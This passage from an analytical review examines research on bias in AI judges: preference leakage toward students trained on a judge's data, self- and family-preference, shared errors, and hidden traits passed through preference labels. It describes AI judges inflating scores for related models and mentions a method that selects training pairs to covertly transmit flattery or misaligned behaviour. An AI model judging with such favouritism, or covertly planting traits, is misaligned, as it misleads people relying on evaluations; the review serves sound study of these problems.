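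| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% → 4.5% | 1.4% → −1.2% |

The four clearly positive scores stayed positive, but one of them moved by ten points, after varying by only a fraction of a point in the three repeats with unchanged wording. This is a reason to be wary of small differences between scores. On Arena-Hard, for example, the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini score 8.4 points higher than the Mistral students (37.1% against 28.7%), a smaller difference than a new prompt alone can produce.

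Judges can also favour their own students in Chinese. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini write Chinese training data, trained a newer model, Qwen-3-8B, on it, and used Chinese versions of both benchmarks. The PLS was 51.8% on Arena-Hard and 12.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.9% and 17.4% for the same student model in English. The Chinese training prompts came from a different collection, so these differences may not be due to language.

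### The pair that scores near zero

GPT-4o and Llama have a PLS between −1.5% and 2.3% in the main experiment. A PLS near zero shows only that the two judges agree. They may agree because neither favours its own student, but they could also agree because they make the same mistake.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gives its own Mistral student a win rate of 61.6% against Llama's student, and Llama gives GPT-4o's student 60.3%. Gemini, which trained neither, gives GPT-4o's student 65.8%, so these results show no sign that GPT-4o inflates its student's win rate compared with an unrelated judge.

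On a sample of 100 AlpacaEval questions, human annotators preferred GPT-4o's student 62% of the time, according to Li and colleagues. Both judges rated that student higher on the same questions, with GPT-4o preferring it 67.8% of the time and Llama 72.1%. The PLS for those questions is −5.1%, but this negative score does not rule out leakage. The results are consistent with GPT-4o favouring its student by six points, if Llama favours that student even more, and equally consistent with the student being better in ways that the annotators missed.

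On Arena-Hard, the score for the Qwen students is near zero because GPT-4o's relative excess for its own student (+19.1%) and Llama's for its own (−17.1%) nearly cancel. Both values are large because Llama called 51.8% of the comparisons a tie and GPT-4o only 29.6%, so GPT-4o awarded more wins to both students. With ties excluded, GPT-4o's student won 81.5% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 80.9% when Llama did. An evaluator who looked only at GPT-4o's verdicts on its own student would have reported strong favouritism, although the excess came mostly from GPT-4o's lower tie rate.

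Counting ties as half wins would not help here. It would raise the PLS for this contest from 1.0% to 8.5%, because Llama's many ties would pull its win rates towards 50%. This would benefit the weaker student, which is Llama's own.

In their first version, Li and colleagues suggested another explanation: GPT-4o prefers the way Llama models write, and Llama's students inherited this advantage, which offset GPT-4o's bias towards its own students. They cited old MT-Bench data, in which GPT-4 picked a Llama model over other models 79.5% of the time and humans did so 73.6% of the time. Later versions leave this explanation out, and the human votes on the students don't support it. GPT-4o gave Llama's student a lower win rate against its own student (32.2%) than the annotators did (38%).

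### Which judge leans most

Because the PLS adds two judges' biases together, separating them takes an outside yardstick. Li and colleagues asked three trained annotators to compare the Mistral students' answers to those 100 AlpacaEval questions, and took the majority vote. The annotators agreed with each other 78.6% of the time on average. Subtracting the human win rate from each judge's win rate, as given in Li and colleagues, shows how far the judge overrates its own student:

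| Judge | Opponent's generator | Own student's win rate, humans | Own student's win rate, judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o | 47.0% | 59.8% | +12.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.3 | 64.0% | 82.9% | +18.9 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | 53.0% | 58.4% | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 62.0% | 67.8% | +5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 | 36.0% | 39.0% | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 38.0% | 27.9% | −10.1 |

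Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini is the most biased, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The differences fall in that order, but they aren't equally strong evidence. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a human win rate near 50% is about ten points either way. Gemini's two differences are outside that margin, while GPT-4o's excess of five or six points is well within it.

A further difficulty is that judges also depart from the human votes when neither student is their own. Gemini overrated GPT-4o's student against Llama's by 14.2 points, and GPT-4o overrated Llama's student against Gemini's by 10.0, almost twice its excess for its own student. Favouritism towards a judge's own student can't explain either result. Gemini's 18.9-point excess against Llama's student may therefore come largely from rating Llama's student poorly, as it also did when the opponent was GPT-4o's. Noise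 in the human votes could add to the gap, since random votes pull a win rate towards 50% and make any steadier judge look extreme when the students are unequal.

The contest between GPT-4o's student and Gemini's is better evidence. The annotators split 53 to 47, so noise of that kind would hardly matter, and Gemini still gave its own student 12.8 points more than they did. The result is nearly the same on all 805 questions when the baseline is Llama, which had no student in this contest. Llama gave GPT-4o's student a win rate of 49.5%, compared with 55.1% from GPT-4o and 36.8% from Gemini. GPT-4o was therefore 5.6 points above Llama, and Gemini was 12.7 points below. For the Qwen students, the corresponding differences are 5.4 and 13.1 points. Whether the baseline is the annotators or Llama, about two thirds of the disagreement behind the 18.4% comes from Gemini.

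## When preference leakage is stronger and what carries it

After the main experiment, Li and colleagues changed one condition at a time to see what raises or lowers the PLS: how closely the judge was related to the generator, the student's training method, the share of its training data that came from the generator, the student's size and the type of question. To limit costs, they ran most of these tests on one pair, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. This pair's PLS averages 23.6% across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the highest of any judge pair with Mistral students. The results therefore describe a case of strong leakage and may not hold for the GPT-4o and Llama pair, whose PLS is near zero.

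Small differences between these scores mean little, since a reworded judging prompt alone moved this contest's average by four points.

### How close the judge is to the generator

| Link between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
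| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, the generator was a Mistral student of the judge. The next student was trained on the generator's answers to either the prompts it had learned from or the same number of new ones. The second-generation students show about as much leakage as the first, with lower scores on Arena-Hard and higher scores on AlpacaEval. The averages differ by about four points at most, a difference that changing the prompt wording can also produce.

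A 7-billion-parameter Mistral can copy GPT-4o's headings and phrasing far more easily than it can copy GPT-4o's knowledge. Preference leakage remained almost as strong after passing through this model, so it probably depends more on style than on knowledge. The effect also persisted on new prompts, so the intermediate model must have been applying the judge's habits to questions it had not seen in training, rather than repeating memorised answers.

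For the family rows, Li and colleagues kept the students and replaced both judges. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in as judges from the same series, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges from an older one. They attribute the low score of the older pair to differences in architecture and training data. But the older models are also weaker judges, and a weak judge lowers the PLS even if its bias stays the same. Suppose both judges decide a share ε of their comparisons by tossing a coin. The gap D between the win rates they give the same student then shrinks to

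D′ = (1 − ε) D

and when the students are about equal, the PLS shrinks in the same proportion. A fall from 8.9% to 2.8% would take coin tosses in about two thirds of comparisons. That is a lot, but not unthinkable for early judges. Claude-v1 usually changed its verdict when two very similar answers were swapped, and a verdict that depends on position is as good as a coin toss.

The earlier fall, from 23.6% to 8.9%, may largely reflect the removal of one unusually biased judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which accounted for about two thirds of the original disagreement. Weak judges can't explain the fall, since Gemini 1.5 Pro is larger than Flash and GPT-4 Turbo was good enough to be AlpacaEval's regular judge.

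A later experiment suggests that distance between series does not fully explain the 2.8% PLS for the two older judges. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 judge the answers of the student that Gemini 1.5 had trained. This is also a change of series, yet the PLS with GPT-4o was 17.5%. Part of that came from GPT-4o, which was still judging its own student. If GPT-4o's share of the disagreement stayed near one third, Gemini 2.0 contributed about 12 points, four times the total for the two older judges. Weak judging is therefore a more likely reason for the 2.8%. A direct test would have GPT-3.5 Turbo train its own student and then grade it. If the score were still close to zero, the cause would be the judge's ability and not its distance from the generator.

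### Text, labels and examples

Fine-tuning on the generator's answers gives the average PLS of 23.6% reported above. DPO gives 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval), and putting four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, gives −2.7%.

Li and colleagues connect the low DPO score to earlier findings that training on pairs of answers makes a model less likely to memorise its data. But their comparison changes both the training method and what GPT-4o supplied. The fine-tuned student learned from 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, while the DPO student received only GPT-4o's labels on pairs of answers.

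Those labels also overlap, because GPT-4o and Gemini will often choose the same answer in a pair, and both students then train on the same label. If the two models agreed on three pairs out of four, only a quarter of the labels could make their students differ. In fine-tuning, by contrast, nearly every training answer differs between the two. One would therefore expect labels to produce a low score under almost any training method.

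Some evidence suggests that DPO itself offers no protection. Magistrali and colleagues trained students on one biased judge's choices using both DPO and fine-tuning, and DPO passed on far more of the bias for two of their three target traits. A developer who runs DPO on answers that the generator wrote should therefore not count on a figure like 5.2%, though nobody in this line of work has measured that case.

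The −2.7% for in-context examples means that each judge slightly preferred the other's student, but a value this close to zero most likely reflects no effect. Four examples are very few compared with 30,000, and the result may not hold for prompts with hundreds.

### The generator's share of the training data

Many developers mix one model's answers with text from other sources. To imitate this, Li and colleagues kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of each generator's answers and filled the rest of the 30,000 with either human-written text or UltraFeedback's original answers, which come from many models, such as WizardLM and Falcon. Both students in a comparison got the same kind of added text, so habits learned from it are unlikely to explain a difference between them.

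The PLS rose with the generator's share of the student's data, with no threshold below which a mixture was safe. Li and colleagues describe the relation as directly proportional, a stronger claim than a steady rise. If it held exactly, a student with 10% of its data from the generator would have a PLS of about 2.4%, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with Arena-Hard's 500 questions. Finding no leakage in a student with little generator data therefore shows only that any leakage is small.

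### Student size

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini train and judge students of 13 sizes from three model families.

| Student | Average | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 26.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 24.5% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 23.4% | 30.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 31.1% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 30.6% | 38.0% | 23.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 35.4% | 50.7% | 20.1% |
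| Qwen-2.5 7B | 27.2% | 32.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 27.9% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 31.8% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 30.2% | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 24.1% | 30.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 25.7% | 33.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 25.6% | 31.7% | 19.4% |

They conclude that smaller students generally show more leakage. In support of this, the smallest student in each family scores higher than the largest on both benchmarks, by 2.4 to 8.1 points. The sizes in between don't follow a consistent order. Qwen-2.5 3B has the highest average in the table, above both the 0.5B and the 14B model. That average depends on one Arena-Hard score of 50.7%. On AlpacaEval the same student scores 20.1%, lower than three of the other four Qwen-2.5 models. Since a new judging prompt can move an Arena-Hard score by ten points, the 50.7% is weak evidence for any conclusion about 3B models.

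Ties raise the PLS on Arena-Hard and could explain some of the trend there. If two small students often give equally bad answers, their judges will call more ties. AlpacaEval has no ties, and the PLS gap between the smallest and largest students in each family is narrower on that benchmark.

Li and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn little from a strong generator except features that recur in every answer, such as format, while a larger model also learns content. Ordinary data contamination, by contrast, is stronger in larger models because they memorise more. The results fit equally well with another explanation, that two tiny students both write poor answers, so a judge sees little difference in quality and its own preferences can matter more. A classifier that predicts which generator taught a student could distinguish between the two explanations. If small students copy format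 more faithfully, their answers should be easier to classify than those of large students.

### Kinds of question

GPT-4o sorted the benchmark questions by subject into seven categories, including mathematics, programming, writing and daily life. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable answers. A sum has one right result, which both judges can check, but there are many ways to write a letter or structure a program.

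GPT-4o also classified the reasons in the judges' explanations. Leakage was lower when judges cited completeness than when they cited fairness and responsibility, a category that covers whether advice is feasible and accounts for risks. This evidence is weaker because the reason a model gives for a verdict may not be what produced it.

Li and colleagues end their discussion by saying, in effect, that leakage is greater for objective questions. This is evidently a slip, because it contradicts their own heading and the results they have just described. These results are fairly rough. If the 500 Arena-Hard questions were spread evenly, each category would have only about 70, and they report no significance tests for the categories. Programming is also an odd example of a subjective subject, because a program either runs or fails. It probably belongs with writing here because the judges read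 the code and did not run it.

### Whether judges recognise their students

Preference leakage might be carried by recognition, with a judge favouring its student, a model trained on data the judge produced, because it recognises the student's answers. Other researchers had already linked a model's preference for its own text to an ability to recognise it. Li and colleagues tested whether three judges could recognise their own students' answers. In one version, the judge saw a single answer and had to classify it as its student's or not. In the other, it saw two answers and had to pick its student's. Guessing would be right half the time in both versions.

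| Answers shown | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.0% | 53.2% | 41.8% |
| Two | 52.0% | 44.2% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues read all six figures as close to guessing, but the last, Llama's 29.8%, is too low for that. A judge that is wrong in 70% of cases is detecting some difference between the answers and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Llama may have picked the better answer as its own student's, which would usually be wrong because that student usually loses. But the same habit would have put Gemini well above 50%, because Gemini usually prefers its own student's answers. Gemini scored 44.2%, so the 29.8% remains unexplained.

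Newer models are no better at identifying which model wrote a text, even when the text is their own. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, a text and a list of all ten names, and asked which model had written it. The models were right 10.3% of the time at one text length and 10.9% at the other, while random guessing would score 10%. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with those two families, so they apparently relied on reputation to judge authorship.

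The text still contains information about its source. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify which of the three students had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time on answers held back from training, against 33% for guessing. BERT had an advantage over the judges because it had learned from thousands of labelled examples and they had none. So the judges' failure shows that they can't name the source when asked, but not that they are unaffected by it.

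Prompted models also do better when they can pool many answers. Jang and colleagues asked two models, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Solar Pro 4, which of four candidates had taught each of 19 freshly trained students. A model's verdict on each student was the name it chose most often over many prompts. On conversational questions, the two models identified the teachers of 12 and 15 students. After further training, the signal in conversation was much harder for them to find. They traced at most one of the twelve public descendants of DeepSeek-R1's students to DeepSeek-R1 from conversation, but 11 or 12 from maths answers. A method that counts grammatical patterns traced all twelve from either kind of text.

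A judge may therefore respond to familiar text without being able to report that it is familiar. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Each of five chat models was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of uncertainty) per token at about 70 billion. The experiment did not test whether a student's imitation of its teacher has the same effect on the teacher.

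### Rewriting the answers

To find out which features the judges respond to, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before judging. In one version it removed style, meaning tone, sentence rhythm and punctuation habits. In another it removed formatting, and in a third it changed the wording by substituting synonyms and reordering phrases. All three versions were supposed to keep the original meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as judge.

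| Version judged | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cuts the PLS almost in half, and removing format reduces it nearly as much. This is the best direct evidence that surface features carry preference leakage, because the experiment changes the text itself and measures the effect on the score. Wording accounts for 6.3 points for GPT-4o and Gemini but only 0.6 for Llama and Gemini, so Li and colleagues' claim that wording matters little holds for the second pair but not the first.

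The three reductions for GPT-4o and Gemini are 8.5, 7.7 and 6.3 points, which add up to 22.5, more than the original 17.5 points of leakage. Each kind of rewriting must therefore remove some of what the others remove, so the experiment can't show how much of the leakage comes from style, format or wording. Some overlap is to be expected because Qwen-3-8B, whatever its instructions, puts both students' answers partly into its own words, which makes them more alike and gives the judges less to disagree about. A rewrite with no instruction to remove anything would have been a useful control. If that alone had lowered the PLS to 12%, for example, removing style would explain only the last three points of the reduction.

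Li and colleagues also infer that GPT judges are especially sensitive to style and Llama judges to formatting. The table offers little support for this, because each score combines two judges and the difference between removing style and removing format is small: less than a point for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 0.1 for the Llama and Gemini pair.

More than half of the leakage remains after each rewrite, and more than three quarters remains for Llama and Gemini. Some of it may be style that Qwen failed to remove. When Sun and colleagues told four chat models to write plain text without lists or bold type, a classifier could still identify the model 91.4% of the time, down from 96.3%. Randomly shuffling the words of each answer also made little difference, so word choice alone is enough to identify a model. But overlap in word choice may not be enough to identify a student model's teacher.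 Wadhwa and colleagues found that the similarity between a student's text and its teacher's was not a reliable guide, and that grammatical patterns worked better.

The remainder could also come from an answer's content, meaning which points it includes, how cautious its advice is, or what it gets wrong. It could also be an ordinary difference in what the judges prefer, which the PLS would count too. Li and colleagues did not report a run that removed style, format and wording together, which would show how much is left for content to explain. Paraphrasing did not reduce the bias when they later tried it as a remedy on other data.

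### Shared mistakes

Errors are the easiest part of content to study. A judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether judges give higher scores to models that make the same mistakes they do.

Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

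κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models give the same answer, and c_exp is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 36% of questions, and they would pick the same wrong option on another 5.3% (0.4 × 0.4 / 3), so c_exp is 0.413. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or 0.49. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of their final choices.

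Goel and colleagues asked models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, both with and without multiple-choice options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the solution. On average, a judge's marks had a correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the model it was judging.

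Much of that correlation comes from ability, because good models get higher marks and also resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for each. It was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B and tended to be higher for small judges.

The control is imperfect. As an example of bias, Goel and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen-2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). But their appendix notes that Qwen-2.5 chat models did particularly well in free text compared with multiple choice, so Qwen-2.5 7B may have deserved part of its higher mark. Goel and colleagues also say they have shown only a correlation, because nobody knows how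 to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

However, shared errors probably do have a causal effect, because a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and a student gets 60 of those 80 right and everything else wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions the judge doesn't know, the judge accepts those 12 and gives the student 72% instead of 60%. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, with three wrong options per question, the score would be about 67%.

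The 60% figure is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, models weaker than the judge scored too high, and models related to the judge often gained most.

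Shared errors can also reveal undisclosed links between models. On the smaller leaderboard, when Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Neither group tested whether students trained on a judge's answers acquire the judge's mistakes, so the evidence that shared errors contribute to preference leakage is incomplete. It would be surprising if students acquired none, but how many they acquire matters. Shared errors should matter most on questions with one right answer. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on those questions, which suggests that shared errors contribute little to the PLS. They are more of a threat when a judge marks facts or calculations without an answer key.

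An unrelated judge protects less against shared errors than against shared style. Both groups found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge. The PLS does not detect a mistake that both judges share with a student.

### Traits that pass through labels

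The small DPO effect raises the question of how much a judge can pass on through choices alone. In the experiment with number strings by Magistrali and colleagues, the text itself could hardly carry anything. The student, Qwen-2.5 7B, produced five continuations for each list of numbers. The judge read each continuation c under the prompt about loving cats and under a neutral one, and the score was

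Δs(c) = log P(c | cat prompt) − log P(c | neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. One student trained on these pairs, and another trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Both then answered multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The table shows, in points, how much more the first student preferred the target animal than the second did.

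| Target animal | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 |

The DPO comparison is persuasive because both students saw the same numbers and differed only in their labels, which were swapped for one of them. The student with normal labels gave the cat a higher probability than the student with swapped labels did on 82% of the questions, and the lion on 96%. For the panda it was 52%, no better than chance. DPO had 30,000 training pairs and fine-tuning only 10,000 examples, so part of DPO's lead may come from the larger dataset.

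The judge conveyed somewhat more than the single bit per comparison that Magistrali and colleagues describe, because it also chose which two of the five continuations to keep. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five, which is about 4.3 bits. Keeping only the best and worst also made every label informative, whereas an ordinary judge has to label whatever pair it gets.

They also report that the effect strengthens when the student goes through a second round of judging and training, but their results show this only with fine-tuning, where the gap for the lion grew from 2.26 to 3.72 points. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals, falling from 13.34 to 8.24 points for the cat.

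The result most relevant to ordinary evaluation is in the appendix, where the judge read two continuations, chose one, and then chose again with the order reversed, much as a normal judge does. When only a system prompt biased the judge, the student with normal labels came out ahead on 0% of questions for the cat, 12% for the lion and 34% for the panda. These figures are below 50%, so the preference moved in the wrong direction. Training the judge itself to love the animal helped with the lion and the panda but not the cat. A hidden trait can pass through labels when they come from the judge's internal probabilities, but ordinary verdicts did not transmit it reliably.

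The student and judge were also copies of one model, unlike GPT-4o and Mistral. Another method seems to work between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who start from an existing set of preference pairs and keep those whose labels a model agrees with more strongly under a biasing prompt. The selected pairs look unrelated to the prompt, yet other kinds of model pick up the behaviour when trained on them. In a follow-up that aimed to transmit flattery or misaligned behaviour, the selection kept 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Selecting so few pairs leaves much more room for a hidden signal than labelling every pair does.

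GPT-4o's usual preferences are enough to explain the 5.2% leakage that Li and colleagues found with DPO, without any hidden signal. GPT-4o labelled ordinary answers according to those preferences. If it tends to choose answers with headings and a summary, the student model will learn to write them, and GPT-4o will then favour the student's answers.

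## Telling favouritism from real quality

When a judge gives high scores to models related to it, the judge may be biased, or those models may be better. The PLS addresses this by having two judges evaluate the same pair of student models. Studies of self-preference and family preference use other checks, such as human scores and questions with known answers, and they show how easily real quality can be mistaken for favouritism.

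### Comparing judges instead of candidates

In the family-preference experiment of Awuni and colleagues, judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared those families' answers to 194 prompts. Four families form six pairs, and each judge judged every pair in both orders, which makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. If the two orders produced different winners, the pair counted as a tie.

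A family's support from a judge is its average result over its comparisons. Each comparison is worth one point, and each of the four families takes part in half of the comparisons, so a judge's four support figures always add up to 2.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three does not separate favouritism from quality. The Qwen judge gives its own family 62.0% and the others 46.0%, while the Yi judge gives 49.7% and 50.1%, which suggests that Qwen is heavily biased and Yi is not. However, the other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% on average and Yi's only 42.1%, so the Qwen and Yi judges both supported their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did.

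| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average for the other families | Other judges' average for this family | Gap between candidates | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Write the support that judge j gives candidate family c as

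P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is candidate c's average support across all four judges minus one half, and γ_jc is the amount judge j adds to that average. The γ_jc terms sum to zero across candidates for each judge and across judges for each candidate.

Take the judge from family f. It gives its own family P(f, f), and since its four figures add up to 2, it gives the others an average of (2 − P(f, f))/3. The gap between candidates is therefore

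P(f, f) − (2 − P(f, f))/3 = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

In this result, b_f is the family's general strength, which does not depend on its own judge. It contributes 8.4 of Qwen's 16 points and takes 8.0 points away from Yi. Across the four families, this gap correlates at 0.95 with ability estimated from all the pairwise results. Four families would normally be too few to trust a correlation, but here the formula explains it.

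Now keep the candidate fixed and compare judges. The other three judges' additions for family f sum to −γ_ff, so they give it an average of 0.5 + b_f − γ_ff/3. The gap between judges is

P(f, f) − (0.5 + b_f − γ_ff/3) = (4/3) γ_ff

With general strength removed, each family still gets a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points from its own judge, with an average of 6.7. The lift no longer increases with ability (the correlation is −0.24).

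The correction removes whatever all four judges agree on, which may not be quality. If all four overrate long answers and Qwen writes the longest ones, the correction treats the inflated part of Qwen's scores as real strength. The PLS has the same limitation.

The four lifts also affect one another. When the Gemma judge gives Gemma a win it didn't earn, another family loses that comparison. If the loser is Llama, Llama's support from outside judges falls, and the Llama judge looks more generous by comparison even though it did nothing. Suppose each judge adds some amount d to its own family's support and takes it evenly from the other three. Family f's lift is then

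lift_f = d_f + (1/9) × the sum of the other three judges' d

Solving this for the published lifts gives 6.9 points of real bias for the Gemma judge, 6.0 for both Qwen and Yi, and only 1.3 for Llama. Awuni and colleagues put Llama's lift between 0.7 and 6.0 points with 95% confidence. Subtracting about 2.1 points of spillover gives a range that includes zero, so the Llama judge may not be biased.

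The size of the average lift is less certain than its direction. The lift was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, which varied the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge lowered it from 6.7 to 3.7 points. Swapping the order within a pair changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. These pairs count as ties, which hides any favouritism in them. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the average lift was 21.1 points, but this isn't a corrected estimate, because the Qwen judge supplied many more of these pairs than the Gemma judge.

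### What human labels and text likelihood add

A judge's extra support could still be justified. The Yi judge, for example, may assess Yi's answers more accurately than the other judges do. To check, Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers with graduate training in language technology to label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. They dropped one labeller for poor-quality work under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had verdicts from all four judges.

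They then fitted a model that predicts a judge's support for an answer from whether the judge and the model that wrote the answer belong to the same family. The coefficient was 0.370, so sharing a family multiplies the odds of support by about 1.45. When they added the human verdict as a second predictor, the coefficient rose slightly to 0.382. They conclude that quality as people see it does not explain the family effect.

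That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the coefficient could hardly have fallen. All four judges graded every pair, so each answer had exactly one judge related to the model that wrote it, whether or not people liked the answer. The human verdict therefore contains no information about which judge is related, and it can't explain any of that judge's effect. Nor can answer length or general ability, which Awuni and colleagues also added without much change. In models of this type, adding a useful predictor often raises the other coefficients a little, which would explain the 0.382.

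A better test would use the labels to check whether the related judge picked human-rejected answers more often than the other three judges did. If so, its extra support for those answers is a mistake. If the extra support fell mainly on answers that people preferred, the related judge would be the more accurate one.

Likelihood, by contrast, depends on the judge, because the same text can be more predictable to one judge than to another. Adding the likelihood of each answer's first 400 characters to a model with the usual controls cut the family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, the 61% drop mentioned earlier. The odds advantage of sharing a family fell from a factor of 1.35 to 1.12.

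This does not prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Qwen's text is predictable to the Qwen judge because the two are related, so likelihood partly measures relatedness. If judges favoured related models only because they take the same positions on deposit law, those models' text would still be more predictable, and adding likelihood would still reduce the coefficient. Coefficients in such models also change scale when a predictor is added, so the percentage drop does not measure how much of the bias familiarity causes.

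Researchers could separate favouritism from real quality by rewriting answers to be more predictable to one judge while people still rate them equally good. Until someone does this, high likelihood under the judge is a useful warning sign of favouritism, and familiarity is a plausible cause.

### Subtracting the human score

Spiliopoulou and colleagues take a different route and adjust each score for quality directly. Their regression, slightly simplified, is

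judge's score = δ_j + β_j S + γ_j [own answer] + λ [same family] + η_d + error

S is the human score for the same answer. δ_j adjusts for how generous or strict judge j is, and β_j for how closely its scores follow human scores. η_d adjusts for the aspect of quality being scored, such as completeness. Each term in square brackets equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the bonus judge j gives its own answers and λ is the bonus it gives answers from related models.

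Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, the other terms are zero, and people give two letters 0.5 each. The judge gives the other model's letter 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own letter 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If people gave the judge's own letter only 0.2, the judge would give it 0.41, so the two letters would seem about equally good and nobody would notice the bonus without the human scores.

Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six aspects, and the nine models scored them too. GPT and Claude judges gave answers from other models in their own family higher scores than the human scores justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The pattern for a judge's own answers was similar but not identical. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, the older Claude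 models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text.

The bonuses are small, but they can change which of two good models ranks first because the differences between good models are also small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured.

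The method depends on the human scores, which were noisy. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but matching scores are more likely when nearly every answer gets a high mark.

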